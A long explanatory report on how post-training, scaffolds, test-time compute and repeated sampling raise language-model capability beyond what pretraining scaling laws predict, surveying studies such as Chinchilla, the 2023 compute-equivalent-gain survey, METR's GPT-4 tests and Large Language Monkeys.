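# Capability gains from post-training and test-time compute, and what forecasts based on pretraining miss

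## What pretraining scaling laws predict and what comes after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training.

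Scaling laws are formulas that relate the computing power used in pretraining to how well the resulting base model predicts text. Developers use them to plan training runs, and forecasters have used them to estimate when AI will reach particular levels of ability. But hardly anyone uses a base model as it is. The systems that write software or solve research problems have had further training, can use tools and may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and the formulas don't account for any of these.

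### The scaling law

Researchers score a base model on text it did not see in training. At each position, they record the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The negative logarithm of that probability is the error at that position, and the average error over the text is the pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

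Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that running a model, called a forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 because it also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

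The most widely used form of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. Each shrinks as a power law, so multiplying N by ten divides A/N^a by the same factor whatever the starting value of N.

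If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between parameters and data, the reducible loss follows a power law in compute too. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, which cuts it by about 11%. Cutting the remaining reducible loss by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the 0.05 exponent by fitting the whole loss, with no floor term E in their formula. Adding a floor changes the numbers quite a bit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the 2022 data from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. These give a compute exponent, ab/(a + b), of about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third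 of the reducible loss. But for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is floor, so ten times the compute lowers the total by less than 3%.

How far the curve can be extrapolated beyond its data is less settled. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widened. Forecasts can be much more accurate when the training recipe is carefully standardised. Marin, a project that develops models in the open, published a forecast before it trained the largest model in its Delphi series. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Most of that loss is presumably irreducible,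 so the error may be nearer 2% of the reducible part, which is still very good.

### From loss to task scores

Forecasters want to know whether a model can fix a bug or solve an equation. Predicting this from the loss takes a second step, which is much less precise than predicting the loss itself.

A comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues shows how loosely pretraining loss tracks benchmark performance. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Although that is a drop of little more than 1%, the score on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on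 every part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, yet it did worse in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Nobody could have predicted the size of the MMLU gain or the exceptions from the loss alone.

One reason for the gap is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Another is that researchers measure loss by giving the model the correct preceding text for each prediction, so a mistake doesn't affect later predictions, whereas a model solving a problem has to continue from its own mistakes. A small gain in prediction can therefore look like a new ability on tasks with many steps. If a solution has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 8% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in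 about 60%.

Benchmark scores also depend on things that have little to do with ability. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, mentions a mathematics test that requires answers to be formatted inside a box, and multiple-choice tests that base models can handle only when they are surprisingly large. Partly for this reason, the Microsoft team uses loss to guide pretraining and leaves most benchmarks until later.

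*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how often the second step, predicting task scores from loss, works. Across 46 tasks from an earlier study, scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were mostly noise, or showed no trend. Measuring loss on a different set of texts could also reverse which of two training corpora looked better. The data came from two research projects, so the 39% may not hold in other settings.

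Forecasts work better in more controlled settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss tracked capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers 66 tasks, a conventional curve predicting accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56%, and a neural network that also used each model's earlier scores reduced this to 1.99%. Marin splits the second step in two. Below about 10^21 FLOP, its models score near chance on the benchmarks, but the probability they give to the right answers rises smoothly, so the team forecasts that probability first and then converts it into a score with a curve fitted to other models.

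All of this concerns base models.

### From base model to working system

The Microsoft model is a convenient example to follow through the later stages. It has about a trillion parameters, with about 35 billion active for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, mathematics and programming. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the two stages together used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Microsoft AI, the base model then had broad knowledge, but nothing had yet specified how it should behave, handle long tasks or use compute when answering.

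Post-training typically begins with fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, still by predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts, and training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. Microsoft began this stage with a model that had not been trained on any worked examples of reasoning. Over thousands of training steps, it learned to use outside tools and to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

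Reinforcement learning requires compute beyond what pretraining uses. Each attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model writes, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL...* (2025), and learning from the attempts takes additional compute. The amount was small at first. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, quotes a figure of 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from a Chinese laboratory, and a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between two generations of OpenAI's reasoning models.

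After training, the model usually runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Whoever runs or tests the model can set a token budget, which limits the number of tokens it may use on one task. Test-time compute is the compute the trained model uses on a task.

### Compute spent once and compute spent on every task

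A developer pays for pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning once and can spread that cost over every later user, but each task needs its own test-time compute. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the model would have to write about four billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did. If the same model writes 50,000 tokens per answer, each answer takes at least fifty times as much compute. Its parameters, loss and training compute don't change, but it may solve problems that it failed before if it can make use of the extra tokens.

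Developers already trade training compute against inference compute when they choose a model's size. In the Chinchilla analysis, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. Microsoft AI, whose architecture differs, works with 100 to 200, but trained its actual model on more than 800 tokens per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for such overtraining, which is that a small model is cheap to run. The developer accepts a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved, and in return uses less compute on every task afterwards. So two models with equal pretraining compute can have different losses even before post-training.

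Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, counting each tenfold increase in test-time compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute would then be worth about a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute. Ord warns against relying on this too heavily. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time, and many methods reach a plateau where more compute no longer helps.

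The cost per task also falls over time. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the price. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Performance that at first requires a very large budget may be ordinary a year or two later, so forecasters can't dismiss it.

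### The question for forecasts

*Now this is forecasting* explains Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates AI timelines by extrapolating loss along scaling laws. Policy proposals also use loss-based measures. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. How much capability do forecasts based on pretraining compute or loss miss, and do they always err in the same direction?

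A forecast that leaves out post-training will probably be too low, because developers keep a post-training method only if it helps. Researchers can express a method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. However, a curve fitted to the scores of finished models already includes the effect of the post-training methods in use at the time.

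*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of openly available models to estimate, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models came fairly close to this ceiling on a test of knowledge but fell far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. The ceiling rose more consistently with compute than base models' scores did, dropping in about 5% of comparisons between neighbouring compute levels, compared with roughly 30% for base models. On most of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising at the same pretraining compute, so the older curve's predictions were too low. All six benchmarks are question-and-answer tests or similar, so the stability may not extend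 to long tasks with tools.

Pretraining loss can also help predict performance after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with automatically checked answers. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. However, forecasters also need to know how much reinforcement learning will be used. For one model size, the best share of compute to spend on it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

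Whether a forecast is too low or too high depends on what the forecaster assumed about the stages after pretraining. A curve fitted to finished models will underestimate performance if post-training and token budgets improve faster than they did across those models. It will overestimate performance if they stall, or if a lower loss doesn't improve performance on the task.

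## The 2023 survey that priced prompting, tools and fine-tuning in training compute

By 2023, researchers had published many ways to improve a language model after pretraining, but they had tested them on different tasks, so it was unclear whether ten extra points on a mathematics test were worth more than ten on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) put the gains on a single scale by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. It was the first systematic attempt to measure gains made after pretraining. The estimates came from other researchers' published results, mostly on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, rather than from new experiments.

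### How to estimate a compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it.

In an invented example, a model scores 40%, and a model trained with ten times the compute scores 52%. If a better prompt lifts the first model to 52%, the prompt has a gain of 10. If the prompt adds only 6 points, and scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A prompt that adds 24 points would have a gain of 100, but only if the line continues up to 100 times the first model's compute.

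Published papers rarely include enough models to draw such a line. Davidson and colleagues therefore usually looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. In a few cases they had to interpolate. For one method of checking mathematical solutions, 200 times the compute had raised a score from 52% to 72%. The method added 8 percentage points, so they estimated its gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

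### Tools, scaffolds, selection and new training data

The survey covers five types of technique. The table gives one example of each, with the extra training it needs (as a share of the original training compute) and the test-time compute it uses.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
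| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 on two mathematics tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Solution selection | Trained verifier | over 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data generation | Self-written coding puzzles | over 22 on programming | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. The model writes a request to a tool in its text, the software inserts the result, and the model continues. It doesn't need to be good at long division if it calls the calculator at the right times. On three kinds of test, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its translation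 barely improved despite access to the translator.

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold that explores several approaches to a problem. For a programming task, the model writes candidate programs, runs tests on them, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising attempts. It generates five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each candidate, so it can use 80 times the compute of a single answer. GPT-3.5 running in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the gain of 10 is based on outside estimates.

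Davidson and colleagues gave no compute figure for many scaffolds. One of these let GPT-4 search the web, read equipment manuals and operate laboratory hardware to synthesise chemicals. A model without the scaffold can't do this however long its pretraining, so the gain has no equivalent in training compute.

Solution selection means generating several answers and choosing one, such as the most common answer or the one a scoring model rates highest. In the table's example, a model attempted 7,500 school mathematics problems 100 times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which attempts were correct. At test time, this verifier rated 100 new attempts at each problem, and the researchers used the one it rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on correct solutions but had no verifier.

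Techniques of the fifth type produce better examples for fine-tuning. In one study, models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, an interpreter ran the solutions, and the models were fine-tuned on those that worked. After this fine-tuning, the smallest model beat the largest model without it, which had taken 22 times as much compute to train.

Human examples can have a much larger effect on how well a model follows instructions. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more like those people preferred. This took about 0.3% of the pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, by multiplying a gain of 30 from the demonstrations by one of 130 from the reinforcement learning. The model was both trained and tested on human raters' preferences, which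 inflates the result. On other language benchmarks, the gain ranged from nothing to over 130.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2022, Google researchers showed that a model could solve harder problems if its prompt contained a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. The model imitates the examples and writes its own reasoning before it answers. The method requires no additional training and can be used in any subject.

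The technique helps because a language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before each token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before. A layer can do many calculations at once, but if each calculation depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many the network can do in a row. For example, when a ball is hidden under one of five cups and the cups are swapped repeatedly, the ball's position after each swap depends on its position before it. With enough swaps, a network that has to answer immediately will have too few layers to track the ball.

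If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, that text becomes part of the input for the next token, so processing restarts at the first layer with the intermediate result already available. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing T steps raises the number of serial computations the model can perform from a constant, set by the network's depth, to T. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, the same network can then solve problems it could not solve by answering directly. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but adds substantial power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to that length.

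These proofs concern what a network could compute, and training might never teach it to do so. But the experiments fit the proofs fairly well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports gains on inherently serial tasks and none on tasks that a few parallel steps can solve. It also cites an early test in which accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to answer without intermediate steps.

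The gains in the 2023 survey varied similarly across tasks. On two sets of mathematics word problems, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with a chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without one, a gain of about 9-fold. On a puzzle that involves joining letters taken from several words, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM with a chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter model without one, a gain of more than 67-fold. Most other tests showed smaller gains.

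Even the gain of 9 is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved the model less than it could have, which made the prompt look better. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using Anthropic models that were probably better trained. On seven of the eight tests, chain of thought helped only as much as 1.2 to 2 times the training compute would have. Most of these tests rely less on mathematics or symbols, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. On the eighth, a mathematics test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless, but chain of thought still raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

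### How reliable the 5-to-20 range is

Epoch AI's summary of the study, published under the same title, reports a main result of gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. This fairly describes the typical technique, but the cost figure covers only extra training. Some of the largest gains also need far more compute for every answer, as the table shows.

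The range also doesn't show how much the gain from a single technique depends on the task. A forecaster can't use a gain of 10 on a mathematics test to move a whole forecast forward by a factor of 10 in compute, because more pretraining tends to improve almost everything a little, while a calculator improves only arithmetic.

Selection probably pushes the estimates up. People who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well, and when a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. But many of their figures are lower bounds, so the true gains could be larger. The net effect is hard to know, though the much smaller second estimate for chain of thought is a reason to doubt the top of the range.

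Extrapolation can greatly inflate these estimates. Google's Minerva was a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the fine-tuning was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute. When Davidson and colleagues instead estimated the gain by fitting a line to PaLM's scores, they got 1,700-fold, and 1.2 million-fold when Minerva also took the most common of many answers. They called some of these figures implausibly high. If extra pretraining barely raises a score, any technique that does raise it will appear to be worth a huge amount of compute.

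The gains may not multiply in full when techniques are combined. If techniques worked independently, three with a gain of 10 each would together be worth 1,000 times the compute. In the Minerva data, fine-tuning alone had a gain of about 5 on school mathematics, and also taking the most common of several answers raised it only to about 6. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns like this when several techniques target the same task, but few studies had tested techniques both separately and together. The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 has this weakness, because it is the product of two gains and no direct comparison of models supports it.

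Other researchers have kept using the measure despite these problems. The organisation SaferAI used it in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of around 10 for early reasoning models on three science and mathematics tests.

### METR's test on GPT-4

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers leave a safety margin when they test a model for dangerous abilities, since later techniques might make the model more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how large that margin should be. In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), it gave several versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building small web services and answering research questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

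With a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

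METR found that OpenAI's post-training had helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues had guessed that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. Together, these give post-training a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10, within the headline range.

The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two working out how to prompt the base model. The measured gain from better scaffolds may also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out several obvious techniques. A scaffold can also easily make performance worse. METR's versions of two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than the simple one.

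### What scaffolds add to current models

The models that Davidson and colleagues and METR studied came out between 2020 and 2023 and were far weaker than today's. Developers now train models to reason in writing and use tools, so today's models probably already have much of the capability that once came from clever prompting. More recent studies are mostly about how much a better scaffold (often called a harness) adds.

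Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, have come to depend less on the scaffold. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code came within a percentage point of the best. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result on longer tasks, where neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than METR's own general-purpose ones, with Opus 4.5 or with GPT-5.

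Small differences between scaffolds may be noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 whichever scaffold it used. On a larger set, most differences were within 5 points, but a smaller model lost 8 to 9 points in one scaffold, apparently because the scaffold didn't prompt it to continue when an answer hit the length limit.

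The newest and largest comparison found bigger effects. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds between 7 November and 2 December 2026, on 100 everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. For the typical model, the best and worst scaffolds were 8.3 points apart. The models differed far more, by 47.9 points within a typical scaffold. But among the five best models, the choice of scaffold mattered slightly more than the choice of model, with a spread of 9.6 points against 7.9. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of attempts in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. Some of the difference between scaffolds is noise, because random variation would separate the best and worst of five scores even if the scaffolds were equally good. Several of the researchers also help maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds they tested, although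 it came only third on average.

More test-time compute can help more than a different scaffold. *RIFT* (2026), which tests how faithfully agents can rebuild interactive simulated worlds, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 39.7 in OpenAI's Codex, 43.8 in Claude Code and 42.5 in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. Increasing the model's reasoning effort in Codex from the default to the maximum raised its score to 48.9.

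*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that scaffolds matter less as models improve. It found a 28-point difference between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of research and file-reading tasks, and the gap did not reliably shrink in more capable models. But the weakest scaffold had different tools from the others, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which scaffolds with a planning stage may have made up for. The difference was 14 points when Starace counted attempts affected by a software fault as failures instead of excluding them.

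Scaffolds can have a much larger effect on cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that, in some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Liu and Han found cost differences between scaffolds of up to three or four times for one model, but less than 10% for Claude Opus 5.5.

These studies compare working scaffolds with each other, so they don't measure how much a model gains from having tools at all, which can still be a great deal. Liu and Han cite a study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% when it was minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when it was connected properly. For the leading models, a forecast that assumes a competent scaffold might be off by 5 to 10 points if a better one is used, but it could miss most of what the model can do if it assumes no scaffold.

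## Repeated sampling and search in place of a larger model

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but a user can still run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. The trained verifier in the 2023 survey let a small model beat a much larger one this way. How far extra attempts can replace extra training depends on how often the model is right and whether anyone can tell which answers are right.

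### The chance that at least one attempt is correct

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p, so that each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Every attempt starts from the same prompt and uses nothing from the others, so the attempts are independent, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

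pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including a correct answer. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, 100 attempts have a less than 10% chance of including one, and it takes about 700 to reach 50%. More attempts don't help if the model never produces the answer, and they help little if it nearly always does. With 100 attempts, the gain in percentage points is largest when the chance per attempt is about 5%.

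A model's pass@k on a benchmark is an average over all the problems, and a forecaster can't calculate it from the single-attempt score alone. A model that scores 10% with one attempt per problem might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, in which case ten attempts per problem would raise its score to about 65%. Or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case its score would stay at 10%.

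In practice, researchers draw N answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

If exactly one of ten sampled answers is correct, half of all sets of five drawn from those ten include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5 with p = 0.1, gives 41% and underestimates pass@5 on average.

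Researchers also use pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities.

### Choosing one answer

The simplest way to choose one answer from many attempts is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. This works if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so voting can select the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its mistakes are scattered. But if 40% of its attempts make the same mistake, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose that mistake. Voting also can't find a rare correct answer, and it doesn't suit essays or programs, where no two attempts are likely to match.

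In best-of-n sampling, a verifier scores each of n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier can be ordinary software, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program, or another language model.

Tree search uses the verifier before the answer is finished. In beam search, a common version, the model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the software keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The model then writes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This avoids wasting compute on attempts that start badly, but the verifier has to score partial solutions.

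When these methods choose among k complete answers, their success rate can't exceed pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate of the chosen answers. This gap is very large in some subjects.

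### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempt each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming tasks 10,000 times. They also had a DeepSeek coding model attempt each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite 250 times.

"Large Language Monkeys" measures coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems solved by at least one of k attempts (pass@k). Coverage rose steadily with more attempts on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. This comparison favors repeated sampling because the same tests both selected the successful attempts and scored them. A developer fixing a new bug may not have such good tests.

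On 128 competition-style mathematics problems, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, finding the right answer to all but two. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers without an automatic check, using majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. After that, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

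Some of the coverage is probably luck. On the same mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and with that many attempts a model can guess a short numerical answer without solving the problem. Programs are much harder to guess, and no Pythia model solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts, although Brown and colleagues suspect this was because Pythia had seen little code in training. Luck matters less for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct solutions to easier, school-level problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to look for.

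Coverage often followed a simple curve, in which the logarithm of coverage is a·k^b, with a and b both negative. Like the reducible loss in a pretraining law, the shortfall shrinks as a power law. Under the formula for pass@k, the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with k. The power law appears because a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty, and after many attempts most of the remaining failures are on problems with a tiny p. The fit was looser than for pretraining laws and clearly poor in one case, the smaller Llama model writing formal proofs.

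A small model can make many attempts with the compute or money that a large model uses for one. At equal inference FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on all three mathematics sets, but the larger model was almost always better at competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24.0%.

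Comparing models by FLOP can exaggerate the advantage of small models, because hardware also spends time moving data in and out of memory. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites work in which counting this time removed much of small models' apparent advantage in best-of-n sampling.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Proof checkers accept only valid proofs, but most other verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being correct and accepted, and a chance f of being wrong and accepted. If a user keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is correct with probability p/(p + f). With p = 0.02 and f = 0.01, a third of accepted answers are wrong. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower that fraction, because it depends only on p and f.

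In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems from each model, kept those that passed the benchmark's standard tests, and ran these on a much larger hidden set of tests. Among the solutions they kept, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For many of the weaker models, the kept solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts would not have let these models match it.

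More attempts can even do harm, because the problems that need the most attempts tend to be the hardest, and accepted answers to those problems are more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free compute. If that penalty is much larger than the benefit of a correct program, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

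Better verifiers can raise this ceiling without changing the model that writes the answers. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines the scores of many imperfect judges and reward models, giving more weight to the reliable ones. It estimates reliability mainly from how often they agree, so it needs very few human-graded answers. With Weaver choosing among its answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

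Verification takes compute too. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, beating a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times the inference compute per question. They trained a model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

### Matching the method to the difficulty

Brown and colleagues gave every problem the same number of independent attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed amount of compute gives better results when the method depends on the question. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model was correct.

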